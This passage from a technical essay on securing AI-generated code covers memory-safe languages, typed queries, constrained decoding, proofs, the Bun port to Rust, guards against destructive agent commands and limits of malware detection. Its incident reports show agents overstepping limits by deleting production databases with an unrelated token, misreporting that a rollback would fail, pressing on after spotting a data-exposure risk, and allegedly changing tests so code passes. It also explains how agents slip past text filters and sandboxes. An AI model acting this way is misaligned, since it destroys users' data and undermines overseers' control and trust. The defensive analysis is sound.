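3. `drop(report)` takes ownership of the text and frees it.
4. The last line still uses `title`, but no reference may outlive the value it borrows.

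An equivalent C program would compile and print whatever the memory now contained. Rust's rules also reject some harmless programs, such as the obvious way to write a list in which each item points to both its neighbours.

The compiler often can't determine whether an array index will be in range, so it adds a check that stops the program if the index is too large. An attacker may still be able to crash a service by supplying such an index, but can't use it to overwrite memory.

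An `unsafe` block permits a few extra operations, including following a raw pointer and calling a function written in C. The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler reject every such block in a package, but it doesn't cover the package's dependencies. A model could also delete the line, so the company should set the ban in a build configuration that the model can't edit.

### Queries and HTML that accept only trusted text

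The rule that a query must be fixed text can also be part of a function's type. A company could declare its own `acme_store.run_query`, which the analysers' published rules didn't cover, like this:

```python
def run_query(sql: LiteralString, values: tuple): ...

run_query("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", (number,))
```

`LiteralString` is a Python type for text that comes entirely from the source code. A type checker that supports it will reject the vulnerable version of the invoice search. With the call shown here, the database searches for `' OR '1'='1` as an invoice number and finds nothing.

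Python doesn't enforce these types when the program runs, so the pipeline has to run the type checker. A value of type `Any` will pass, because `Any` switches type checking off. A query parameter can't stand for a column name, so a page that lets visitors choose how to sort their invoices needs a fixed list of permitted columns.

In cross-site scripting, a visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser. Auto-escaping templates convert characters such as `<` before inserting text into a page, so that the browser displays them instead of reading them as markup. But this doesn't make every part of a page safe. A link address that starts with `javascript:` can run code without containing any character that the template would convert.

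Trusted Types, a browser feature, protects pages that insert text after loading. A site enables it in its response headers, and the browser then rejects ordinary strings in places such as `innerHTML`, where text becomes part of the page. Each string must first pass through a policy, a function that the site's developers write to clean it. Reviewers can then focus on the policies instead of every line that changes the page. They still need to check that each policy cleans its input, because the browser would accept the output of one that returns its input unchanged.

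### Runtimes that grant no access by default

Some runtimes, the programs that execute code, give a script no access to files or the network unless the user grants it. Deno, a runtime for JavaScript and TypeScript, works like this:

```
deno run --allow-read=./invoices --allow-net=api.acme.example report.ts
```

Deno's permissions can limit a script to reading one folder of invoices and contacting one server. If a model has added a line that reads the user's SSH keys, Deno blocks the read, however the code disguises the file name. The permissions don't control what the script does with the access it has, so it could still send every invoice to that server. Operating systems can impose similar restrictions on programs in any language.

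Each of these mechanisms leaves a checker with something short to look for.

| Mechanism | What it prevents | Escape hatches to search for |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | Use of freed memory, access outside an array | `unsafe` |
| Queries typed as `LiteralString` | SQL injection | `cast`, `Any`, comments that silence the type checker |
| Auto-escaping templates | Most cross-site scripting in the page that the server sends | Markers such as `safe` that switch escaping off |
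| Trusted Types | Most cross-site scripting that happens in the browser | Policies that don't clean their input |
| Deno | Access to files and servers outside the granted list | `--allow-all`, and `--allow-run`, which starts other programs without these limits |

### Google's figures for Android

The most detailed figures for memory safety come from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Google reports in *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities had fallen from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

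Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million.

The comparison is somewhat biased in Rust's favour. The C and C++ figure draws on years of discoveries, while much of the Rust code is recent, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws. Teams may also have chosen Rust for different kinds of work. But these differences don't easily explain such a large gap. Even if the Rust code contained 50 undiscovered vulnerabilities, it would have only about 10 per million lines.

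The decline in Android's total is weaker evidence about Rust, because other things changed over the same period. Some new Android code is in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, and Google also uses other defences. One of them, a memory allocator called Scudo, made Android's one Rust flaw impossible to exploit. The flaw was a buffer overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF, and Google fixed it before any public release.

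That flaw was in `unsafe` code, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as Google's C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google has found only one. Vander Stoep suggests that this is partly because `unsafe` leaves most of Rust's checks on, and partly because developers keep these blocks small and review them closely.

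Google achieved this without rewriting all its old code. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* explains that vulnerabilities in older code become rarer as people find and fix them, so Google concentrated on new code and on making Rust work alongside C++. A company can do the same with generated code by requiring models to write new components in a memory-safe language. But memory safety doesn't prevent other kinds of errors, which accounted for more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025.

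### Constraining the model as it writes

Limiting a model to package names on a list is an example of constrained decoding, in which a program blocks any token (a short piece of text) that would break a rule. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) applied this to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types.

In one of their examples, a model has written this much of a function:

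```typescript
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` requires text, but `num` is a number. With invented probabilities, the next step might go like this:

1. The model gives a comma a probability of 60%, a full stop 30% and a closing bracket 10%.
2. The system draws a token at random according to these probabilities and gets the comma.
3. A checker tests whether any continuation could make the program valid. None can, because the comma would end the argument while it is still a number.
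4. The system sets the comma's probability to zero and rescales the others, so the full stop now has 75% and the bracket 25%. It draws again and gets the full stop.
5. The checker searches the operations available on numbers and finds that `num.toString()` gives text, so it accepts the full stop.

In the real case, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` without the constraint, and the code didn't compile. With the constraint, it wrote `.toString()`. An ordinary compiler can't do the checker's job because it only checks complete programs, and the checker has to check programs that are still being written.

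Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of small programming tasks. When the models wrote functions from descriptions, the method cut compilation failures by 75% on one set and 56% on the other. Enforcing only grammar would have cut them by at most 9% and 5%, because most of the errors involved types. The share of functions that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, and the median time per task increased by 39% and 52%.

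These results depend on how the researchers used the method. Their checker doesn't support all of TypeScript, so they kept every program that compiled when generated without it and regenerated only the failures. The constraint therefore couldn't break a working program.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker to every program and got the opposite result. On one task set at a low temperature, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the problems without constraints and 72.3% with them. No model did significantly better with constraints at any of the three temperatures tested.

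In one failure, a model tried to call a function named `isPalindrome` and define it later in the code, which TypeScript allows but the checker doesn't. After writing `is`, the model could only complete the name to one that already existed, so it called `isNaN`, a standard function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave the wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

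Biagiola and colleagues also tried TOML, a simple configuration format for which they could write complete rules. Constraints increased the share of correct outputs by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the researchers removed some of the rules for valid constructs, performance fell by as much as 97%.

Constrained decoding is therefore most useful for simple formats and weaker models, or for retrying after a program fails to compile. It adds little to a compiler's guarantee, since compiling the finished program also catches type errors. A program with correct types can still be insecure unless the types express the security rule, as `LiteralString` does.

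### Programs that come with proofs

Formal verification can enforce rules that ordinary types can't express. The programmer or model writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and supplies whatever proof the checker needs. The Dafny language has a checker built in, Verus adds one to Rust, and Lean is a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs.

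A model may need many attempts to produce a proof. That affects the cost of the method more than its reliability, because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the company can refuse code that has none. The greater danger is a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts numbers, and the model writes this in Dafny:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
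  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires every number in the result to be at least as large as the ones before it. An empty list meets that condition, so Dafny accepts a function that always returns an empty list. The specification also needs the line `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires the result to contain the same numbers as the input.

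The same problem affects security. A proof can establish that the invoice function returns an invoice only if permitted(*u*, *r*) is true for that user and invoice. If the specification wrongly permits every logged-in user, the proof will still succeed. Someone who knows the application has to read the specification, particularly if the model wrote it. Reading the specification can be much less work than reading the program, but it may also be long for complicated software.

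Proof languages also have escape hatches. Dafny's `assume` makes the checker accept a statement without proof, and Lean's `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. A pipeline should reject code that contains either.

### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

The port of Bun, a popular JavaScript runtime, to Rust is a test of what a memory-safe language can do for a large body of generated code. Bun's developers had written most of it in Zig, which leaves programmers to free memory themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, using tokens that would have cost about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the port as a success.

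Memory bugs kept appearing in the Zig version despite extensive testing, including continuous fuzzing and a memory-error detector that ran on every change. The plan for the rewrite, quoted in the Rust forum thread *TWiR quote of the week*, attributes about 88 of 108 bugs to the Zig code. It estimates that the code behind 75 bugs would not have compiled in a language with Rust's ownership rules.

The developers merged the port on 14 May 2026 and released it on 20 August in Bun 1.4 (Bun, 2026). Much of the unsafe code remained.

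| Date in 2026 | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the merge | A search by an outside developer | 10,428 `unsafe` blocks in 736 files |
| 21 May | Bun's own audit | 13,365 `unsafe` blocks |
| 8 July | Sumner | About 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines |

The first count comes from a comment reposted in the FreeBSD forum thread *AI and Rust triggers*. The two counts probably differ because the searches were different, not because the developers added 3,000 blocks in a week. By July, about 3.5% of the lines were in `unsafe` blocks, close to Android's share.

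Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) estimates that the developers could replace about 9,300 of the blocks with safe code. The other 4,000 or so would have to stay, many of them because Bun relies on libraries in C and C++, including the engine that runs JavaScript. Rust does not protect those libraries or the roughly 20% of Bun's own code that was already in C++.

Calls to such libraries can also cause errors in the Rust code around them. In one case, the model's code called the C library libuv to close a connection. The library does this later and needs the connection's memory until then, but Rust freed that memory as soon as the block of code ended. The program compiled because the compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer. A second instance of Claude, which Sumner had told to look for mistakes, found the error before the merge.

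A faulty `unsafe` block can also break code that contains no `unsafe`. wiggels-dev reports that someone filed a complaint about this the day after the merge. According to Random Chaos, the problem was a type called `PathString`, which stores the location of some text. A caller could create a `PathString`, free the text and then ask for the text back, and an `unsafe` block inside the type would return a reference to freed memory. A search for `unsafe` would have found nothing in the caller's code.

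abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a proposed fix that marks the function for creating a `PathString` as unsafe. That doesn't remove the danger, but every caller would then need an `unsafe` block of its own, which a search can find. Bun's audit found other supposedly safe functions with faults and recommends fixing them before reducing the number of blocks.

Miri, which runs Rust programs and checks for violations of the language's rules, can find some of these faults. But according to its documentation, Miri can only check the runs it performs, so a clean result doesn't prove that a function is safe for every caller. Even code with no faulty `unsafe` block depends on the compiler, which can also have bugs.

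Sumner lists 19 known regressions, bugs that the port introduced and the developers have since fixed. In one of them, the code that added a file to a list was inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. Zig runs such code in every build. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler leaves out of the version that users receive, so in that version the file was never added. The code broke no memory rule, and it worked in the developers' test builds.

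Another regression shows the benefit of bounds checks. The Rust port copied an old bug from the Zig code that wrote one element past the end of an array, and a new limit on the number of file names made the bug possible to trigger. The Rust version stopped with an error instead of corrupting memory. Zig can also include bounds checks, but Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux had left them out for speed.

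Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs. After building the same project 2,000 times, it used 609 MB of memory, while the old version used 6,745 MB. These improvements don't measure the effect of Rust alone, because the developers also improved their leak detection, fuzzed more of the code and ran 11 rounds of automated security review. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) argues that thoroughly restructuring the Zig code might also have solved the problem, and that nobody knows which would have been cheaper.

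Bun's tests aren't enough to establish how much behaviour the port preserved. Sumner says the developers didn't skip or delete any tests, but Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics claim the developers changed some so that the Rust version would pass. A company that has a model translate its code should keep the tests where the model can't edit them. It can also hold any change that adds or alters an `unsafe` block until a person has reviewed the change and the surrounding code that the block relies on.

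## Stopping destructive commands

Deleting files is an ordinary operation that most software needs, so a memory-safe language doesn't stop a program from deleting the wrong ones. The danger has grown now that coding agents run shell commands and database statements themselves, often with all the permissions of the user who started them. Whether a command destroys anything valuable depends on its target and what the target contains at the time, and the command's text may not show either.

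| Command | Harmless if | Destructive if |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` | `BUILD_DIR` is a folder of compiled files | `BUILD_DIR` is someone's home directory, or empty |
| `DROP TABLE bookings;` | The connection leads to a test copy | The connection leads to the production database |
| `git clean -fdx`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track | Those files are all build output | One of them is the only copy of somebody's notes |

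One character can also change a command's target. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell replaces an unescaped `~` with the path of that directory.

### Where a check can act

A check can act before the command runs, while it runs or afterwards. The later it acts, the more it can establish about the effect. (A system call, in the third row, is a program's request to the operating system, for example to delete a file.)

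| Point of the check | Information it has | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Command text | The characters | Which parts are commands, the values of variables, the contents of any script that the command starts |
| Parsed command | The programs, their arguments and their order | The values of variables, the contents of scripts, what the target holds |
| System call or database permission | The actual file or table, the operation and the account | Whether the task calls for the operation |
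| Dry run | What the command would affect at present | Changes before the real run, effects that the tool doesn't simulate, what the user meant |
| Recovery | The actual damage | Any data newer than the last copy |

Parsing removes some false alarms. A text rule against `rm -rf` flags `echo "never run rm -rf /"`, but a parser can determine that this command only prints a warning. A parser can also find risky constructions. ShellCheck, which analyses shell scripts, flags the first command in the earlier table and recommends `"${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*`, which makes the shell stop if the variable is empty. This change doesn't protect a home directory if the variable contains its path.

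A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. `git clean -n` lists the files that Git would delete, and `terraform plan` lists planned deletions, so a policy can block them. But many tools have no dry-run mode, and even when one does, someone still has to compare the list with what the user wanted.

### Lists of forbidden commands

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Most harnesses come with rules that allow some commands and block or flag others. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has 120 such rules in 4,700 lines of code, according to Zhong and colleagues.

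Zhong and colleagues also analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 52 reports, a filter that judged a command by its text rather than its effect contributed to the misuse. In 77, the agent used the shell to do something that the harness restricted only in its built-in file tools. These figures illustrate how safeguards fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because public reports over-represent spectacular failures.

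A list of forbidden strings is a weak check because a programmer or model can write code that does the same harm in countless ways. Every general-purpose programming language can delete files, and so can many everyday tools. If one command is blocked, a model may try another to finish its task. A command's text may also not show what it will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. By Rice's theorem, no checker can correctly predict everything a script could delete for every possible script.

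Asking the user to approve each command has the same weakness, because the prompt usually shows the command but not its effect. People also stop reading the prompts. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts.

A language model can judge commands more flexibly than a list can, but it still needs a precise rule. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) gives several wordings of a rule against permanent deletion. One covers a deletion inside a longer chain of commands, even if a backup exists, but excludes a deletion command that the agent only quotes or writes into a script. That wording also leaves overwritten files to a separate rule, so a company that copied only the deletion rule would miss the most common kind of damage. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that Zhong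 and colleagues studied, 44% involved writing to files and 39% involved deletion.

### Permissions and sandboxes

Operating system and database permissions, like Deno's, apply to the file or table itself, however the command is written. An account without write access to a folder can't delete the folder's files, whether by mistake or as sabotage. These checks belong in the grade "settled within a stated scope", where the scope is the accounts and resources that the permissions cover.

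The principle of least privilege is to give each account only the rights its work requires. For a coding agent, that means a separate account, credentials for the test database only, and no production credentials in any file the agent can read.

A sandbox limits which files and network connections a command can reach. Sandboxes contributed to 41 of the 290 reports, partly because they were too strict and blocked legitimate builds and tests. Some harnesses offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and users who keep seeing that offer eventually turn the sandbox off. Sandboxes can also be too loose. An agent can still delete any file it has permission to change, including a week of unsaved work in the project folder.

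Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that makes such damage reversible. The agent works as if its changes had taken effect, but the original files stay intact until the user accepts the changes. The agent can't accept them itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Once the agent has read a secret, nobody can undo that, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive paths.

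The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the change looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. These are the developers' own tests. YoloFS protects only files, so it can't hold back a request that tells a cloud provider to delete a database.

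### An agent told to clean up a database

Suppose a car-rental company tells an agent to delete old bookings left over from testing. The agent should work in the test copy, but it picks up the wrong connection settings and sends this to the production database:

```sql
DELETE FROM bookings WHERE created_at < '2026-10-01';
```

In the test copy, this would remove 300 leftovers. In production, it removes 52,000 real bookings.

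The company's text rule blocks `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` and any `DELETE` without a `WHERE` condition. The `DELETE` that removes the bookings has a condition, so the rule allows it. Blocking every `DELETE` would have saved the bookings, but it would also have prevented the clean-up in the test copy.

The agent's production account has a read-only role, so it can read tables but not change them. The database rejects any attempt to change the bookings table with the error `permission denied for table bookings`, however the agent writes the statement. In the test copy, the agent uses another account that can delete data. The read-only role no longer protects production if the agent finds a more powerful credential.

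**A transaction with a row limit.** A transaction groups changes so that the database can cancel them together. A small program between the agent and the database opens a transaction, runs the statement and counts the deleted rows. It commits the change only if the count is at most 1,000:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM bookings WHERE created_at < '2026-10-01';  -- 52,000 rows
ROLLBACK;                                              -- over the limit
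```

A limit on how many rows an agent can delete would block a very large deletion, but it could still let the agent delete 200 wrong bookings. The limit has to cover the whole task, since small deletions add up. The count of deleted rows can also be too low. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, leaves out rows that it removes from linked tables, and `DROP TABLE` returns no row count. The agent's account should therefore not have permission to drop tables.

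**A tested backup** lets the company restore a copy of the database after the deletion succeeds. If the copy is from 2 a.m. and the agent ran the statement at 3 p.m., the company loses 13 hours of bookings. Point-in-time recovery, which the cloud provider Railway describes in its documentation, also saves the database's log of changes and can restore the state at 2:59 p.m. Someone must still merge in any bookings that arrived after the deletion.

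A backup counts as tested only if someone has restored it and checked the result. A Railway customer had intact backups from April 2026, but each attempt to restore them produced a storage volume that never connected to the database (support thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*).

### Replit, PocketOS and later cases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote in a post that The Stack reproduces that the agent had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database".

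Replit lacked a safeguard separating the development and production databases, and began to introduce one that weekend. The freeze was only an instruction, with no permissions to enforce it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. A model's claims about whether data can be recovered therefore need checking too.

The second case involves PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups with one request to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the live system used for testing. When the agent ran into a credential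 problem, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete volumes.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived token on disk. He explains that a deletion through Railway's API took effect immediately and had no undo, while customers who deleted a volume in the web dashboard had 48 hours to restore it. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. PocketOS lacked a token restricted to its purpose, a delay before deletion, and a backup that the same token could not delete.

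An earlier loss of this kind appears in the thread *Postgress volume lost*, where another customer asks about a volume deleted on 13 April and a Railway employee replies that such deletions are immediate and permanent. The new delay protects only whole volumes, not the tables inside them. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing a group of production tables and is told that Railway can do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

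These accidents still happen with newer models. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 40% of the reports that mention whether recovery was possible describe at least some permanent loss.

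### Measured rates of harmful execution

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the source of many samples in Pourleyli and colleagues' trial, includes a test called RedCode-Exec. The test has 4,050 requests covering 25 risky scenarios, such as deleting the system file `/etc/passwd` or stopping a process that allows remote login. Each agent works in an isolated container, and a script then inspects the result. After the request to delete `/etc/passwd`, for example, the script lists the folder to check whether the file is still there. It records whether the agent refused, tried and failed, or succeeded.

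Most of the 19 agents carried out a large share of the requests. They refused dangerous operations on files and the operating system more often than they refused to run code with security bugs. They were less likely to refuse a request in plain language than the same request written as code. Safety warnings in the prompt reduced the rate of harm, but it stayed high. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The user also asks for the dangerous action directly, so the benchmark measures whether agents comply with dangerous requests more than whether they cause damage through carelessness.

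*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures. Its 212 tasks cover nine kinds of risk, including destructive operations, and each contains either a harmful request or a trap in the files the agent reads. Each task also has a harmless version, and a task counts only if the agent completed that version in all four attempts, so an incompetent agent doesn't look safe. The table shows the share of counted tasks in which the agent caused verified harm in at least one of four attempts at the risky version.

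| Model | In the safest harness | In the least safe harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% | 28.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.5% | 63.6% |

These rates combine all nine risks. The rate for destructive operations may be lower, because they are one of the two kinds of risk on which models have improved most. The researchers also switched off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's sandbox, so the rates are for agents without those safeguards.

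GLM-5.3's worst result came in Codex, whose instructions tell the model to keep going until it has solved the problem. Those instructions may explain part of the gap. In one Codex run, Kimi K3 noted that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, then cited the harness's instructions and went ahead.

Ji and colleagues studied vague but honest instructions, which are closer to the accidents above. They wrote 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches, and ran them on five combinations of model and harness with confirmation prompts off. Depending on the combination, the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted.

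When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe, compared with only 8.6% for the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one". Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Most of the models were small, and stronger models may be more careful. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that an agent will be more hesitant when it could do more damage.

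Learned guardrails reduce the problem but don't solve it. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives its rules from earlier runs that went wrong. On a test set with adversarial steps, it cut the share of abnormal Claude Code runs from 69.0% to 26.7%, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 49% to 42%.

### When the agent needs to delete things

An agent that removes expired bookings needs permission to delete bookings, but an ordinary table permission would also let it delete current ones. The company can instead allow the agent only to call a database procedure that deletes bookings that ended more than a year ago. Or the agent can mark bookings for deletion, and a separate account can delete them a week later. Both limit the damage, but neither helps if the rule for what has expired is wrong and nobody notices within the week.

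Some systems are hard to divide up this way. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded the scope of the task in at most 37.6% of runs when the task changed a single object, such as a branch or a file. The rate was 59.8% for settings that control live traffic and 77.2% for shared infrastructure. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for such changes. A reviewer is more likely to read the requests if there are only a few.

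Isolation fails if someone sets it up wrongly. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that suspected a program of being malicious and tested it on copied files in a folder it called a "sandbox". Nothing restricted where the program could write, and it left ten junk files in the real workspace. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. Before an agent starts work, a company can run a harmless test from inside the sandbox to confirm that attempts to write to a forbidden folder and connect to the production database both fail.

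## Malware and sabotage: why the code alone does not settle the question

A sandbox limits what a program can damage, whatever its author intended. But a package registry, or a company that offers a coding model to the public, can't rely on sandboxes, because the code will run on computers it doesn't control. It has to judge whether code is malicious before passing it on.

### The argument from missing facts

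The argument that the code alone can't settle this has two premises:

1. Whether it is malicious to run a program depends on who runs it, on which systems, and with whose permission.
2. The program's text does not contain those facts.

A deterministic checker that reads only a program's code returns the same verdict wherever the program is used. If the program is harmless in one setting and malicious in another, that verdict is wrong in one of them, so no such checker can be right in every case.

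The unavoidable error rate depends on *q*, the share of requests for the program that are malicious. A checker that allows the program is wrong in a share *q* of cases, and one that blocks it is wrong in 1 − *q*, so the error rate can't fall below the smaller of the two. If one request in 50 comes from an intruder, the checker must either serve every intruder or refuse 49 honest people for each one it stops.

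Four common kinds of program test the premises.

| Program | Legitimate use | Malicious use | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| File encryptor | A company protects its backups | An intruder locks a hospital's records and demands payment | Who owns the files and who holds the key |
| Port scanner, which finds the network services a machine offers | An administrator checks the company's servers | An intruder looks for a way in | Whether the machines' owner agreed |
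| Keylogger, which records what someone types | A researcher studies the typing of volunteers | Someone steals a partner's passwords | Whether the person typing agreed |
| Remote-administration tool | A help desk repairs an employee's laptop | A thief controls a stranger's laptop | Whether the laptop's owner agreed |

The first premise holds for all four, so all are dual-use code. The second holds completely for a port scanner that takes its target as an argument, because the target isn't in the text at all. It also holds for a simple encryptor:

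```python
for path in folder.iterdir():
    path.write_bytes(encrypt(path.read_bytes(), public_key))
```

When a program encrypts files with a public key, only someone with the matching private key can decrypt them. The code doesn't show whether that person is the files' owner or an extortionist.

The code of a keylogger or a remote-administration tool can contain evidence of malice, but that evidence is rarely conclusive. A keylogger that hides its window and sends the keystrokes to a fixed address is more suspicious than one that shows a recording light. A remote-administration tool that installs itself silently is also suspicious, although companies install management software that way too. Evidence of innocence is even weaker, since anyone can add the comment `# authorised test for Acme`.

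Some programs, such as one that spreads by itself and wipes every disk it reaches, have almost no legitimate use. For these, *q* is close to 1, so a service can refuse everyone and rarely be wrong. The argument matters most for tools that many honest people need and some people misuse.

### Cohen's proof

A checker would face another limit even if malice depended only on what a program does. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs, by changing them to include a copy of itself that may have evolved. He proved that no program can tell viruses from all other programs without error:

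1. Suppose there is a program D that examines any program, always finishes, and returns "true" if that program is a virus and "false" if it isn't.
2. Write a new program, CV, that runs D on CV itself.
3. If D returns "false", CV infects another program. If D returns "true", CV infects nothing.
4. Suppose D returns "true". CV then infects nothing, so it isn't a virus, and D is wrong.
5. Suppose D returns "false". CV then infects another program, so it is a virus, and D is wrong again.
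6. D has to return one or the other, so it is wrong about CV either way. The perfect detector in step 1 can't exist.

Like Rice's theorem, the proof gives no error rate. CV is also contrived. A detector that flagged every program containing a copy of the detector would be wrong about CV, but that would be one harmless false alarm. Cohen points out that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, but whichever scheme is used, someone could write a virus that evades it.

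A virus can infect programs without doing harm. Cohen describes a virus that compresses files to save space and asks the user's permission first. By his definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is also a virus. He notes that detecting viruses by their behaviour requires someone to define which uses of the system are legitimate.

The limit on computation is therefore separate from the lack of information. A checker with unlimited computing power, able to work out everything a program would do on any input, would recognise every virus and could list every file that the encryptor would change. (The programs it examined would have to be unable to run the checker, or Cohen's contradiction would return.) But it still couldn't tell whether the files' owner had agreed to the changes, which an ordinary program could check if it had a record of that agreement.

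### Known samples and narrow rules

The most reliable malware check looks for exact copies of known samples. A scanner hashes the whole file and looks for that hash in a list of known malware hashes, so false alarms come mainly from mistakes in the list. This check fits the grade "settled within a stated scope", with the list as the scope.

Changing a single character defeats an exact match. Even a looser pattern is easy to avoid once an attacker knows it. In Cohen's example, a scanner looks for `1234567` in a file's first line, so a virus evades it by using `123456` instead. Exact matching is particularly weak for code a model has just written, because the model can word the program differently each time. It is more useful for the packages the code installs, since attackers often publish the same malware under many names. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and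 colleagues, 2026; not the RedCode team) found only 5,699 distinct extracts among 17,285 extracts of malicious code.

Rules about behaviour can work if they cover a narrow case, such as a package whose installation script reads login tokens and sends them to an unfamiliar server. The setting supplies some of the facts missing from the code, since someone who installs a library for formatting dates has not agreed to hand over their tokens.

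### The accuracy of package scanners

Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The table shows five of the tools. The last column estimates how many false alarms each would raise at about 2,485 uploads a day. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) analysed about that many PyPI packages a day, on average, over 37 days.

| Scanner | What it flags | Precision | Recall | False alarms a day |
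|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the package | Any call to one of 56 sensitive functions | 50% | 99% | About 2,100 |
| GuardDog | Suspicious install scripts and links, and private data that reaches the network | 97% | 90% | 61 |
| GENIE | Narrow patterns, such as three kinds of system data going to one web address | 99.8% | 46% | 2 |
| SocketAI | Code that a language model judges malicious | 98% | 44% | 18 |
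| IntelGuard | Code that a language model judges malicious after comparing it with known malware | 98% | 94% | 37 |

Guo and colleagues explain the differences by distinguishing capability from intent. The same function can start a build script or give an attacker control of the machine. Packj flags the capability, so it catches nearly all the malware but also flags most harmless packages. GENIE requires strong evidence of intent and misses more than half of the malware. SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, so the examples of known malware that IntelGuard retrieves probably account for much of the gap between them. But the researchers had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so the original may perform better.

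These precision figures would not hold in a registry, where malicious packages are much rarer than in the test set, nearly half of which was malicious. Montaruli and colleagues' own detector found 2.48 malicious packages a day, about one in every 1,000 uploads. At that rate, IntelGuard would find about 2.3 malicious packages a day alongside its 37 false alarms, a precision of about 6%. It would miss roughly one malicious package a week.

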